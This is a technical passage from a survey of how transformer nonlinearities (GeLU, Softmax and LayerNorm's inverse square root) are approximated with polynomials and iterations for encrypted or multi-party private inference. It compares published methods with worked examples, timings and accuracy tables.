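On the narrow interval, SPA was 3.25 times as fast as MOAI and had a slightly larger error, though both errors were negligible. On the wide interval, SPA was 1.8 times as fast and its error was about a tenth as large. Raising SPA's degree from 62 to 78 reduced its error on [−20, 20] to 0.000026, with a running time of 5.43 seconds.

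The symmetry explains only part of this lead, since BOLT and PUMA had already used it and MOAI's method can preserve it too. Much of the gain must come from fitting the right quantity and multiplying in an efficient order. Li and colleagues say that another well-optimised polynomial in x² might perform as well.

In theory, NEXUS's approximation was accurate to 0.0007 even on [−20, 20]. The error of 6.49 arose when the server evaluated it on encrypted numbers, where small inaccuracies can grow through a long chain of multiplications. Li and colleagues describe this run as a stress test on a range that they had extended, so it is stronger evidence of the fragility of deep selection circuits than of how NEXUS performs within its intended range.

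The times in the table also exaggerate how much a wide interval slows the computation. To treat all methods equally, the test used ciphertexts with enough levels for the deepest method. The wide-interval runs therefore used larger ciphertexts with more levels, which are slower to multiply. The SiLU tests used one ciphertext size throughout, and SPA took 0.69 seconds on [−5, 5] and 1.34 seconds on [−20, 20], so quadrupling the interval roughly doubled the time. The main alternatives to SPA were closer to it in speed for SiLU than MOAI was for GeLU. On the narrow interval, Park and colleagues' polynomial took 1.12 seconds with practically the same error as SPA, and THOR took 1.85 seconds with a much smaller error.

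### Giving each layer its own polynomial

If every layer uses the same polynomial, the layer with the widest input range determines the degree for all of them. Calibrating the range can lower that degree. SPA reports that Park and colleagues cut the degree of their SiLU polynomial from 83 to 31 this way. The next step is to choose an interval and a degree for each layer separately.

Suppose a model has 12 layers, each with one ciphertext of SiLU inputs, and only two layers have inputs outside [−5, 5]. At the SPA times just given, evaluating SiLU would take 16.1 seconds with the wide polynomial in every layer, or 9.6 seconds with it only in those two layers.

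Layers also differ in how much an approximation error affects the model's output. An error early in the model passes through every later layer, while some layers contribute so little to the answer that a rough fit is enough. The engineer can therefore choose a degree for each layer by estimating how much output error each candidate degree would add and how much time or how many levels it would require. The goal is the combination that needs the least time or fewest levels while keeping the total error below a limit. With five candidate degrees and 12 layers, there are about 244 million combinations. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by going through the layers in order and, for each amount of accumulated error, keeping only the combination that needs the least time or fewest levels. This works if the errors in the output roughly add up, which is a reasonable assumption while they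 are small.

OLA ("optimized layerwise approximation", 2023) and ATLAS (2026), which automates the approximation of transformers for homomorphic encryption, address this allocation problem. Li and colleagues treat allocation as complementary to their own work because a better polynomial reduces the computation needed for each of the options that allocation chooses among. Bootstrapping complicates the allocation because saving one level in a layer may bring little benefit by itself but can be valuable if it lets the server skip a bootstrapping operation.

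SPA's calibration assigns intervals to individual channels within a layer. About 87 per cent of Gemma's channels fit in [−5, 5], so most of them could use the lower-degree polynomial. Encryption makes it harder to reduce computation this way, because all the slots of a ciphertext go through the same sequence of multiplications. The slots can have different coefficients, since the server multiplies by a list of public numbers, but a single channel with a wide interval forces the higher degree on every other number in its ciphertext unless the server packs wide and narrow channels separately. Li and colleagues tested their channel assignments on unencrypted models and timed the encrypted polynomials separately, so the speed of a whole encrypted model with mixed intervals remains to be measured.

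## Replacing the exponential, maximum and division in Softmax

Softmax is harder to replace than GeLU because each of its outputs depends on a whole row of scores. A close approximation usually keeps the maximum, the exponential and the division, while a crude substitution skips or simplifies some of them. As a running example, Softmax converts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 into weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

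### The exponential

Like CrypTen, many MPC systems compute the exponential by repeated squaring:

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ)

The formula works because eˣ is e^(x/2ⁿ) squared n times, and e^u is close to 1 + u when u is small. With n = 5 and x = −1, the calculation starts from 1 − 1/32 = 0.96875. Five squarings give 0.938, 0.881, 0.776, 0.602 and 0.362, while the true value is 0.368.

Each squaring doubles the relative error, so the result gets worse as x moves away from zero. With five squarings, it is 1.6 per cent too low at −1 and 24 per cent too low at −4. CrypTen's eight squarings reduce these errors to 0.2 and 3 per cent. The absolute error stays small in either case because the exponential is tiny where the relative error is large. With five squarings, the absolute error is at most 0.009 for inputs from −32 to 0.

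PUMA uses five squarings and returns 0 for any input below −14. Dong and colleagues chose that limit because their system keeps 18 binary digits after the point, and e^(−14) is smaller than 2^(−18), the smallest positive value those digits can represent. Without the cut-off, the formula's value would start to rise again below −32 and reach about 244 at −70, where it should be practically zero. The cut-off requires a comparison for every score.

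A Taylor polynomial, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, has a similar weakness. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2026) say in *PowerSoftmax* that NEXUS uses one of degree 8. It gives 0.137 at −2, where the true value is 0.135, but 0.53 instead of 0.018 at −4, and 201 instead of 0.0003 at −8. A system therefore has to clip or shrink the input first. For x = −8, it can evaluate the polynomial at −1, where it is very accurate, and square the result three times. Repeated squaring is the simplest case of this method, with the two-term polynomial 1 + u, which may be why Dong and colleagues call their formula a Taylor series.

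### The maximum

Subtracting the maximum guards against the limits of a system's number format. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025), a two-party MPC system, uses 64-bit numbers with 16 bits after the binary point. A product temporarily has 32 bits after the point, which leaves room for values up to about 2.1 billion. Without the subtraction, the exponential of a score above about 21 would overflow in the last squaring and wrap round to an unrelated number, possibly a negative one. If every score in a row were below −12, all the exponentials would round to zero, and the system would have to divide by a sum of zero.

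Subtracting the maximum prevents both failures. It also keeps the sum of n exponentials between 1 and n, so the division has a known range of inputs.

Finding the maximum can take longer than the rest of Softmax. Kei and Chow count 116 rounds for CrypTen's Softmax on 128 scores, of which the exponential takes 8 and the reciprocal 28. Most of the others go to the maximum. Under CKKS, *HETAL* (2024), a system for training classifiers on encrypted data, computes the larger of two numbers as

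max(a, b) = a · comp(a, b) + b · (1 − comp(a, b))

where comp is 1 if a is at least b and 0 otherwise. A polynomial has to approximate that jump, and the server has to repeat the comparison in about log₂ n stages, rotating the ciphertext to bring different scores together. Each stage adds the depth of another comparison.

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row does not change the Softmax output, so a rough upper bound can replace the true maximum. *CGF-Softmax* (2026), a paper on a Softmax method for CKKS, describes several ways to choose this bound. EncryptedLLM uses a fixed value measured on training data, while Tricycle and ARION estimate a bound from the statistics of the scores. Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, also avoid comparisons when running Llama-3-8B under CKKS, and instead use calibrated intervals with a safety margin.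 They found that inputs to the model's nonlinear functions had the same typical scale on Wikipedia articles and general web text, though some layers differed.

If the bound is too low, some differences are positive and the exponential's polynomial receives inputs outside its interval. If it is too high, every exponential is tiny. Subtracting 20 from the example row would leave a sum of 0.000000024, which a system with 16 binary places would round to zero.

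### The division

Newton's method replaces division with a series of multiplications that find the reciprocal of the sum s. One more multiplication per score then gives the weights. PUMA computes one reciprocal per row instead of dividing each exponential separately, so BERT-base with 512 tokens needs about 74,000 reciprocals instead of 38 million divisions.

The range of s determines how many steps the method needs. Suppose a row has 128 scores, so s lies between 1 and 128, and the first guess for 1/s is 1/128 for every row. If s is 1, the guess is 99.2 per cent too low. Newton's method squares this relative error at each step, which reduces it very little at first. The error takes ten steps to fall below 0.1 per cent, and each step uses two multiplications in sequence. CKKS systems often use Goldschmidt's iteration, a related method that needs less depth per step. Zimerman and colleagues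 ran it for 21 steps, which required three bootstrapping operations in a row.

Cho, Hanrot and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation*, split Softmax into smaller, safer steps. They compute Softmax on scores divided by a power of two, then undo the scaling by repeatedly squaring the weights and dividing them by their new sum. Halving the example row gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, with Softmax weights of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. Their squares are 0.207, 0.076, 0.028 and 0.010, which add up to 0.322. Dividing by that sum gives 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, which are the weights of the original row.

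The advantage is that n weights adding up to 1 always have squares adding up to between 1/n and 1. No division then involves a sum close to zero, and the exponential only has to be approximated on a narrow interval. For rows of 256 scores spread over a range of 128, five rounds of squaring and dividing are enough. The drawback is depth, because each round contains another division. *CGF-Softmax* reports that the method used up to 52 levels in its tests. Cho and colleagues reduce the time per row by processing the sums from many rows together in one ciphertext. Even so, computing Softmax for a 128-token input in all 32 layers of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model took about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

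Kei and Chow avoid the exponential, the maximum and the division by adapting an iteration that Zheng and colleagues had used for image networks. It starts with equal weights of 1/n and repeats the following step t times:

yᵢ ← yᵢ · (1 + (xᵢ − m)/t), where m = Σₕ xₕyₕ

Here m is the average score under the current weights, so each step raises the weights of scores above the average and lowers the others. The weights always add up to 1. In the example row, the first of 16 steps changes the four weights from 0.25 each to 0.273, 0.258, 0.242 and 0.227. After the last step, they are within 0.01 of the Softmax values.

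The method is reliable only if the largest and smallest scores differ by at most t. Kei and Chow therefore clip every score to the range from −4 to 12 and use 16 steps. This takes 41 rounds for any row length. For 128 scores, it took 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.37 for CrypTen, but sent 1.3 times as much data. Clipping removes the differences between scores above 12, so scores of 20 and 13 would receive equal weights, whereas Softmax would give nearly all the weight to the first. Kei and Chow accept this risk because a word is usually closely related to only a few others, so large scores are rare.

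*CGF-Softmax* moves the division into the exponent. Dividing by a sum s is the same as subtracting ln s before taking the exponential, and the method estimates ln s from the row's mean μ and variance σ²:

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ − μ − σ²/2 − ln n)

The estimate would be exact for a very long row of normally distributed scores. The example row has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25, which gives weights of 0.600, 0.221, 0.081 and 0.030. These sum to 0.93 instead of 1, but their ratios are exactly those of Softmax.

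The method needs only 7 to 10 levels. On the same processor, it took 3.25 seconds to process a 256 × 256 matrix of scores, while Cho and colleagues' method took 107.65 seconds. It is inaccurate for rows with one dominant score. For a row of 127 zeros and a single 10, the formula gives the 10 a weight of 108, while Softmax gives it 0.994. *CGF-Softmax* relies on fine-tuning to make such rows less extreme, so the method can't simply replace Softmax in a model that keeps its original weights.

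### 2ReLU and 2Quad

2ReLU comes from SecureML, an MPC system that Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang published in 2017. It replaces each exponential with ReLU(x) and keeps the division:

2ReLU(x)ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) / Σₕ ReLU(xₕ)

Replacing the exponential with ReLU removes the need for a maximum, because ReLU grows no faster than its input. The system must still compare each score with zero, but it can do all the comparisons at once. Negative scores get a weight of exactly 0, so a row with no positive scores sums to zero, and the division fails unless the system adds a small constant.

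In *MPCFormer*, Li and colleagues removed the comparisons as well by replacing ReLU with a square:

2Quad(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ + c)² / Σₕ (xₕ + c)²

The paper sets c = 5. The parties can square a whole matrix of scores in one round of communication, and a score of 20 becomes 625, whereas the exponential would make it about half a billion. On film reviews of 512 tokens, with GeLU left unchanged, BERT-base ran 1.76 times as fast with 2ReLU as with the original Softmax, and 2.65 times as fast with 2Quad.

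The sum in 2Quad can be large. A row of 512 scores near zero gives about 12,800, and Newton's method then needs a first guess below 0.00016 to converge. CrypTen's standard formula never gives a first guess below 0.003, so an implementation has to scale the sum down first.

The table shows how 2ReLU and three versions of 2Quad divide the weight in the example row.

| Function | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
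|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2ReLU | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2Quad, c = 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 2Quad, c = 5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2Quad, c = 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

With c = 5, 2Quad gives the top score about three times the weight of the bottom one, compared with 20 times under Softmax. The difference matters more in long rows, where many small weights add up. If one token has a score of 10 and 511 others have 0, Softmax gives the high-scoring token 98 per cent of the weight, while 2Quad gives it 1.7 per cent.

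2Quad also puts low scores in the wrong order. The square is smallest at −c, so with c = 5, a score below −5 gains weight as it falls. A score of −12 gets as much weight as a score of 2, because both give 49. A larger c moves the minimum further from the usual scores but makes the weights even flatter, and a smaller c does the opposite. Li and colleagues report that 5 worked well and conclude that the choice could be flexible, but they give no results for other values.

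The turning point causes a problem with masking. Attention has to ignore some positions, such as the padding that fills out a short text. Standard code adds negative infinity, or a very large negative number, to the scores at those positions, and the exponential turns them into zeros. Under 2Quad, a masked score of −10,000 would produce a square of nearly 100 million and take almost all the weight. Li and colleagues describe a solution in an appendix. The model computes the squares from the unmasked scores, then multiplies each by 1 to keep the position or 0 to ignore it, in both the numerator and the denominator. *THE-X* (2022) describes a similar difficulty with infinite masked scores. It replaces Softmax with a small network trained on random scores between −3 and 3, so an infinite score is far outside the network's training range.

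### PowerSoftmax

Zimerman and colleagues use a higher power and no added shift:

PowerSoftmax(x)ᵢ = xᵢᵖ / (ε + Σₕ xₕᵖ), where p is even

An even power turns negative scores into positive numbers, so no weight can be negative, but it also discards the sign of the score. With p = 4 and no ε, the example row gets the weights 0.89, 0.06, 0 and 0.06, so the score of −1 counts as much as the score of 1 and more than the score of 0. 2Quad has the same fault, but its shift moves the turning point from 0 to −5. A model trained with PowerSoftmax must learn to give unimportant tokens scores near zero instead of large negative ones.

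A higher power makes the weights sharper. Zimerman and colleagues got their best results with a power p between 4 and 8. A power of 2 made the weights too flat, and powers above 8 made training unstable. Computing x⁴ takes two squarings, one more than 2Quad needs.

The constant ε makes the division easier. If every score in a row is close to zero, so is the sum of powers, and its reciprocal can be very large. Adding ε = 0.001 keeps the denominator from falling below 0.001 and the reciprocal from exceeding 1,000, so a polynomial or an iteration has a bounded range to cover. Ordinary code also adds tiny constants to avoid dividing by zero, but Zimerman and colleagues use much larger ones to reduce the depth. They build ε into the model before training, so the weights adapt to it.

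They also replace the sum with the mean, which is possible because the length of the text is public. A sum grows with the number of tokens, while a mean stays in roughly the same range for short and long texts. The same change would help with the large sums in 2Quad.

Doubling every score makes Softmax sharper but leaves PowerSoftmax unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, because the factor 2ᵖ cancels. During training, the model can therefore divide each row of scores by its largest absolute value to prevent overflow. Zimerman and colleagues then train the model to keep its scores small so that it can skip this division under encryption.

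The time saved grows with the length of the text, because the number of exponentials grows with the square of the length, while the number of divisions grows linearly. Zimerman and colleagues report the following times for all six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on one graphics card.

| Method | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PowerSoftmax | 2.7 s | 8.6 s |
| Taylor polynomial and Goldschmidt division | 3.6 s | 83.9 s |
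| Cho and colleagues' method | 7.4 s | 173.4 s |

### Attention without a division

Some designs remove the division by no longer requiring the weights to add up to 1. BPMax, from the Powerformer system, computes (x + c)ᵖ with an odd p and divides by a fixed public number, which can be done as a multiplication. *CGF-Softmax* reports a depth of 2 for BPMax. An odd power preserves the order of the scores, but a score below −c gets a negative weight.

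A fixed denominator suits only some rows. With p = 3 and c = 5, the cubes for the example row add up to 748, so dividing by 748 makes the weights add up to 1. Raising all four scores by 3 would leave Softmax's weights unchanged, but BPMax's would add up to 3.45, making the output of attention more than three times as large. *CGF-Softmax* found that BPMax lost substantial accuracy, even after fine-tuning, on tasks with 77 or 150 possible answers and on image classification. According to the paper, BPMax is good enough for small models on simple tasks.

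Scaled-ReLU attention applies ReLU to each score and multiplies the result by a constant, so a weight no longer depends on the other scores in the row. Several of the PowerSoftmax researchers had used this design in 2024. It avoids the division, but under CKKS it needs a high-degree polynomial for every pair of tokens, while PowerSoftmax needs a deep calculation only once per row. The researchers could not train a 32-layer model with scaled-ReLU attention and suspect that the missing normalisation made training unstable. In a 12-layer model, it reached a perplexity of 9.12, compared with 8.48 for Softmax and 8.69 for PowerSoftmax.

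Linear attention changes the order of the matrix products. Ordinary attention multiplies a matrix of queries Q by the transpose of a matrix of keys K to get the scores, applies Softmax, and multiplies the result by a matrix of values V. If nothing nonlinear comes between the two products, then

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

and the model never has to compute the full table of scores. For 512 tokens and 64 numbers per token in each attention head, the left side takes about 34 million multiplications and the right side about 4 million. Dividing by the public number of tokens keeps the output at a reasonable size without a secret division.

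The weights in this simple version are the scores times a constant, so the example row gets 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.25. They can be negative, and they do not emphasise high scores as strongly as Softmax does. Other versions first apply a function that makes the queries and keys positive, then divide by a row sum, which reintroduces the division. *THE-X* rejected one linear design because it computed its division with Newton's method and the error was unbounded in full-scale attention. MPCViT, an MPC system for image models, uses linear attention, but Kei and Chow point out that such a system cannot run an ordinary model like GPT, which is built for Softmax.

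### What a language model needs from Softmax

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, tested which properties of Softmax matter to a trained model. They changed Softmax in ten language models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, without retraining them, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The study involved no encryption and aimed to speed up attention on Nvidia's B200 graphics card, whose matrix units are far faster than its exponential units.

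In one test, they divided the range of scores in each row into 32 intervals, narrower near the top, and rounded every score to the nearest boundary before taking the exponential. Perplexity rose in all ten models, by between 0.05 per cent (Mistral-7B) and 0.82 per cent (Gemma-2-2B). In a coarser test, they subtracted the row's maximum from each score, took the exponential and rounded it to a power of two. This can change an exponential by as much as 41 per cent, yet perplexity rose by more than 1 per cent only in Llama-3.1-70B, where it rose by 1.5 per cent.

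Changing the shape of the function did much more damage, though Zhu and colleagues report these tests in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they kept the scores above the row's average but gave them equal weights, changing any one of the 28 layers raised the loss. In another test, they kept the 32 intervals but made the weights rise in equal steps from the lowest interval to the highest, instead of exponentially. This raised the average loss by 8.33, making perplexity about 4,000 times as high.

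They also compared flattening the weights with sharpening them, scaling both changes to move the weights by the same average amount. At the smaller of the two amounts tested, flattening did more harm than sharpening in seven of the ten models and less in two, with no clear difference in the other. A single measure of how far the weights have moved therefore cannot predict the damage.

Zhu and colleagues did not test 2Quad, so any conclusion about it is an inference. 2Quad flattens the attention weights and, like the equal-step version, lacks the exponential's steep rise, so putting it into a trained language model without retraining would probably do serious harm. The results do not show whether retraining could repair that harm, because the weights of all ten models stayed fixed. All ten models also predict the next token, and a BERT classifier might be less affected.

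The rounding tests are more encouraging for close approximations. If a language model can tolerate exponentials that are wrong by up to 41 per cent, the 24 per cent error of PUMA's formula at −4 may do little damage, although PUMA's errors all go in the same direction, unlike rounding errors. Rounding would be of little use in an encrypted system, because finding the right interval for each score would take many comparisons.

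## Computing or removing LayerNorm's inverse square root

Many private inference systems replace GeLU and Softmax but keep LayerNorm unchanged. MPCFormer does this, as does *PriViT* (Dhyani, Mo and colleagues, 2023), a method for speeding up image transformers under MPC. Dhyani and colleagues ignored LayerNorm because they found it "far harder to Taylorize" than the other two functions, meaning harder to replace with a low-degree polynomial. Keeping the original function is practical under MPC because LayerNorm takes only a small share of the total time. CKKS has no inverse square root operation, so the server must build one from additions and multiplications.

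### The range of the variance

The main obstacle to approximating the inverse square root with a polynomial is the wide range of its input, the variance v. In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) found variances between 1 and 1,000,000,000 in transformers they had trained with a simplified attention. Over that range, 1/√v falls from 1 to 0.00003. An error of 0.001 is negligible at the low end, but at the high end it is over thirty times the correct value. A single polynomial would have to be extremely accurate everywhere to be useful at both ends.

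Dividing the variance by a constant moves its range but leaves the ratio between the ends unchanged. Careless scaling can also push values outside the range that the encryption supports. According to Zhang and colleagues, NEXUS avoids some divisions by working with d·xᵢ − S, where d is the number of values per token and S is their sum. The squares of these terms sum to d³ times the variance. For BERT-base, with d = 768, that is about 453 million even when the variance is 1, which is outside the supported range. After attention, MOAI first divides the total by d², which leaves 768 times the variance.

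Engineers can narrow the range by measuring each layer separately. Llama uses RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm that skips the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared value. In their encrypted Llama-3-8B, Fan and colleagues fit a separate approximation of the inverse square root for each RMSNorm, using the range observed in sample texts, widened by a factor of 1.2. The system also rotates the model's internal vectors to spread outliers over many values. This helps elsewhere in the model but doesn't narrow the inverse square root's input range, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

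The alternative is to train the model to produce smaller variances. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues added each layer's largest variance to the training loss, which lowered the maximum in one model from about 3,300 to 300.

### Goldschmidt's iteration

Iterative methods cope with a wide range better than a single polynomial does. *SecFormer* uses one that Robert Goldschmidt described in 1964. It first divides the variance v by a public constant η, giving q = (v + ε)/η, which should lie between 0.001 and 2.99. It then sets p = 1 and repeats three assignments:

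m = (3 − q)/2, p ← pm, q ← qm²

With q = 0.25, p should approach 1/√0.25 = 2.

| Step | m | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 1.264 | 1.738 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 1.123 | 1.951 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 1.024 | 1.998 | 0.998 |

The method works because every step multiplies p by m and q by m², so q always equals its starting value times p². When q reaches 1, p is the inverse square root of q's starting value.

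In exact arithmetic, p takes the same values as in Newton's method with a first guess of 1. But each step takes two rounds, instead of three for Newton's formula as usually written, because the parties can compute m² and pm in the same round and qm² in the next. Starting from 1 also avoids computing a first guess, for which CrypTen needs an exponential. *SecFormer* counts 22 rounds and 7,040 bits for 11 steps. It describes CrypTen's LayerNorm as a square-root routine followed by a separate division, which at CrypTen's default settings would take 54 rounds and 16,768 bits. Most of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the division.

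Small values of q need the most steps. When q is close to zero, m is close to 1.5, so each step multiplies q by at most 2.25. Starting from 0.001, q reaches only 0.76 after nine steps. The iteration then converges quickly, and after 11 steps p is 31.60, within 0.1 per cent of the correct 31.62.

Eleven steps are not enough at the top of the stated interval. If q starts at 2.99, the first m is 0.005, which reduces q to 0.000075, and the remaining steps have to raise it from there. After 11 steps p is 0.27, less than half the correct value of 0.58. For starting values of q up to about 2.94, 11 steps keep the error within 0.1 per cent.

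If q starts above 3, m is negative. Starting from q = 4, the first step gives m = −0.5, p = −0.5 and q = 1, and later steps leave p and q unchanged. The result has the right size but the wrong sign, so LayerNorm would flip the sign of the token's whole vector. Starting from q = 6, q grows to 13.5 and then to 372, and the calculation soon overflows.

The choice of η therefore matters, and *SecFormer* sets it to 2,000. A variance of 500 then gives q = 0.25 and p = 2. Since p approaches √η/√(v + ε), the system has to divide it by √η to undo the scaling, which gives 2/√2,000 = 0.0447, the same as 1/√500. The last line of the printed algorithm divides by η instead, which gives 0.001, about 45 times too small. This is probably a misprint. The correct factor, 1/√η, adds no work because the designers can multiply it into γ in advance.

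The paper also writes the variance as a sum of squares without dividing by n. If the software does the same, the interval from 0.001 to 2.99 covers true variances from about 0.003 to 7.8 in BERT-base, and the output must be corrected by another factor of √768. If the software divides by n, the interval covers variances from 2 to 5,980. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which definition the constant was chosen for.

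Under CKKS, each step uses about two levels, so 11 steps would use about 22. *Felid* (2026), a system for fine-tuning transformers on encrypted data, similarly reports around 20 levels for a sufficiently accurate LayerNorm. Its bootstrapping leaves only 12 levels, so it bootstraps the scaled variance before the inverse square root and again partway through.

### Starting from a better guess

With a good first guess, Newton's method needs considerably fewer steps. A guess 10 per cent too low is 1.5 per cent too low after one step and 0.03 per cent after two. *FESC* (2026), which combines CKKS with MPC, compares the secret value with several public boundaries at once and uses the results to select a guess from a public table. The table also holds the square of each guess, which removes a multiplication from the first step. Comparisons add substantial overhead to GeLU, but RMSNorm needs them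 only once per token.

A large enough table can replace the iteration. Li and colleagues' survey describes two systems for GPT models that look up the inverse square root directly. One of them, SIGMA, first converts the variance to a 13-bit floating-point number, so the table needs at most 8,192 entries. Floating-point numbers suit this lookup because they keep the same relative precision for large and small values.

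In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, the user computes the nonlinear functions. At each LayerNorm, the server sends the user only the variance, so the user sees one number per token there instead of the full vector.

### Comet

Since LayerNorm needs an inverse square root anyway, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comet*, rewrote the other two functions to use the same routine. They start from ReLU, which equals (x + |x|)/2. The absolute value |x| is √(x²), and adding ½ under the root rounds off the corner:

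GeLU(x) ≈ (x + √(x² + ½))/2

An inverse square root is enough to compute a square root, because √s = s · (1/√s). The replacement for GeLU keeps the x/2 term exactly but is 0.35 too high at zero and 0.11 too high at ±2. For Softmax, Comet uses 2ReLU and computes each ReLU in the same way, without the ½. The inverse square root also gives the division by the row's sum, because 1/s is the square of 1/√s.

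Comet gets its first guess of 1/√x from a well-known programming trick. The bits of a floating-point number, read as an integer, roughly give its logarithm, and the logarithm of 1/√x is −½ log x, so a halving and a subtraction are enough to produce the guess. Secret shares complicate this because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Xu and colleagues assume that the two shares are about equal in magnitude, which they ensure by adding 8,192 to the random mask. A value of 3.1 might then be split into shares of 8,195.098 and −8,191.998.

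This solution has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The guess depends on the sizes of the shares, which the secret value hardly affects because it is so small compared with 8,192. With the same mask, changing the value from 3.1 to 0.5 changes the guess by less than 0.01 per cent, although the correct answer rises from 0.57 to 1.41. The printed formula therefore gives a nearly constant guess of about 0.5. Newton's method can work from that guess when the inputs are around 1, but it can fail for inputs much above 12. The shares are also no longer uniformly random, so they could leak information about the value. Xu and colleagues maintain that the shares reveal only a sign.

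The BERT-base results fit this reading, since using the initial guess alone lowers accuracy and a few Newton steps restore it. All the scores come from models trained on the task.

| Model | RTE | STS-B | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original functions | 70.8 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 58.9 |
| Comet's functions, computed exactly | 71.5 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 57.9 |
| First guess only | 64.6 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 52.6 |
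| Three Newton steps | 70.8 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| Four Newton steps | 71.5 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 57.8 |

### Removing the standard deviation

The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) contrasts iterative methods, which preserve accuracy but add considerable overhead, with designs that change LayerNorm to remove the inverse square root.

| Design | Replacement for LayerNorm |
|---|---|
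| THE-X | γx + β |
| Liu and Liu | γ(x − μ) + β |
| Powerformer | γ(x − μ)/R + β, with R a fixed public number |

The last two are the same kind of function, because γ can absorb R. They differ in how their designers find the scale. *EncFormer* (2026) adopts Powerformer's version.

All three replace each token's own standard deviation with a scale that is the same for every token. If a token's values are twice as spread out as usual, LayerNorm brings them back to normal size, while the replacements leave them twice as large. This matters more in deep models. BERT-base has 24 LayerNorms after its attention and feed-forward blocks, and if the values grew by 20 per cent between each one and the next, they would end up about 66 times too large. A quadratic such as Quad would amplify them further, as would any polynomial evaluated outside the interval it was designed for.

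*THE-X* trains its LayerNorm replacement in a separate stage, keeping the rest of the model fixed and adjusting γ and β so that each output matches that of the original LayerNorm. Most inputs to LayerNorm were between −1 and 1, but some reached 10,000, which made the outputs difficult to match. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, reduced these extreme values, but too much of it lowered accuracy on tasks that test whether one sentence implies another. Removing LayerNorm accounted for 1.08 of the 1.48 points lost on average on GLUE, and for 1.71 of the 1.90 points lost on a task that labels the names in a text. These results come from BERT-tiny, which has only two layers, so errors had little room to accumulate.

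Liu and Liu (2023), in *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt*, tested deeper models. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time, starting with the last layer, fine-tuned the model after each replacement, and kept the replacement only if accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They also penalised internal values above a bound, which they lowered gradually from 32 to 16. In the larger models, they could replace only some of the LayerNorms. In BERT-Medium, which has eight layers, replacing the later ones reduced accuracy on MRPC by less than 1 per cent, but training no longer converged once those in the first two layers were replaced. The first two layers may have needed the original function because a change of scale in an early layer affects every layer after it.

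Batch normalisation also uses fixed scales under encryption, because it normalises with statistics from a batch of examples during training and keeps those statistics constant afterwards. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues found that their language models did not converge with it. An image model trained, but its accuracy fell from 59.4 to 39.0 per cent. Adding further normalisation layers and rescaling the attention brought it back to 59.1 per cent.

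### Classifiers and language models

An error in the inverse square root multiplies all of a token's normalised values by the same factor. Suppose the last LayerNorm makes a model's final scores 10 per cent too large, so that 2, 1 and 0 become 2.2, 1.1 and 0. A classifier's answer stays the same, but the probabilities go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.693, 0.231 and 0.077, which changes a language model's perplexity.

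Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Softmax and Layer Normalization with Guaranteed Normalization for Edge Devices*, make the same distinction. Their work concerns small chips that run models on the user's own device, and involves no encryption. They define normalisation error as how far the sum of the Softmax weights, or the standard deviation of LayerNorm's output before γ and β are applied, is from 1. They argue that GLUE tolerates such errors, because only the order of the scores matters, but that perplexity does not tolerate them. As evidence they cite an earlier chip design that raised perplexity by 3.29 per cent when it approximated Softmax and GeLU, and by 13.68 per cent when it also approximated LayerNorm.

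Their own circuit computes LayerNorm with a form of Newton's method and keeps the standard deviation very close to 1. The perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo rose only from 13.72 to 13.74, and BERT-base's average GLUE score did not fall. Because this design is accurate on both kinds of task, we can't tell from its results how much error GLUE would tolerate. The GLUE task STS-B is also an exception to the argument, since the model has to rate similarity instead of choosing between labels. *THE-X* lost the most on this task, with a fall of 4.4 points in one of its two correlation measures.

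## Running the approximated model with its original weights

A polynomial that matches GeLU to three decimal places can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy, because its errors pass through later layers and combine with those from the other approximations. Only a test of the whole model shows whether the original weights still work.

### Replacing one function at a time

An engineer first scores the original model on held-out texts, meaning texts not used in training or in choosing the approximation intervals. The engineer then replaces only GeLU with its polynomial approximation, keeps the original weights, and scores the model again on the same texts. The engineer repeats this test for Softmax alone, for LayerNorm alone, and finally for all three together.

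The separate runs show which function's approximation reduces accuracy. The last run, with all the functions replaced, is necessary because an error in one function changes the inputs to the next and can push them outside the interval that the engineer measured on the original model. If the fully converted model scores about as well as the original, it needs no retraining. If one function causes most of the loss, raising the polynomial degree or widening the interval for that function may take less work than retraining.

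Most of this testing needs no encryption. A polynomial gives nearly the same values on ordinary numbers as on encrypted ones, and runs far faster. Fan and colleagues report that their encrypted Llama-3-8B took 366 seconds to process a 128-token input on one graphics card. At that rate, the 29,536-question test described below would take about four months. The engineer can instead simulate the rounding and noise that encryption adds, then check a small sample under real encryption.

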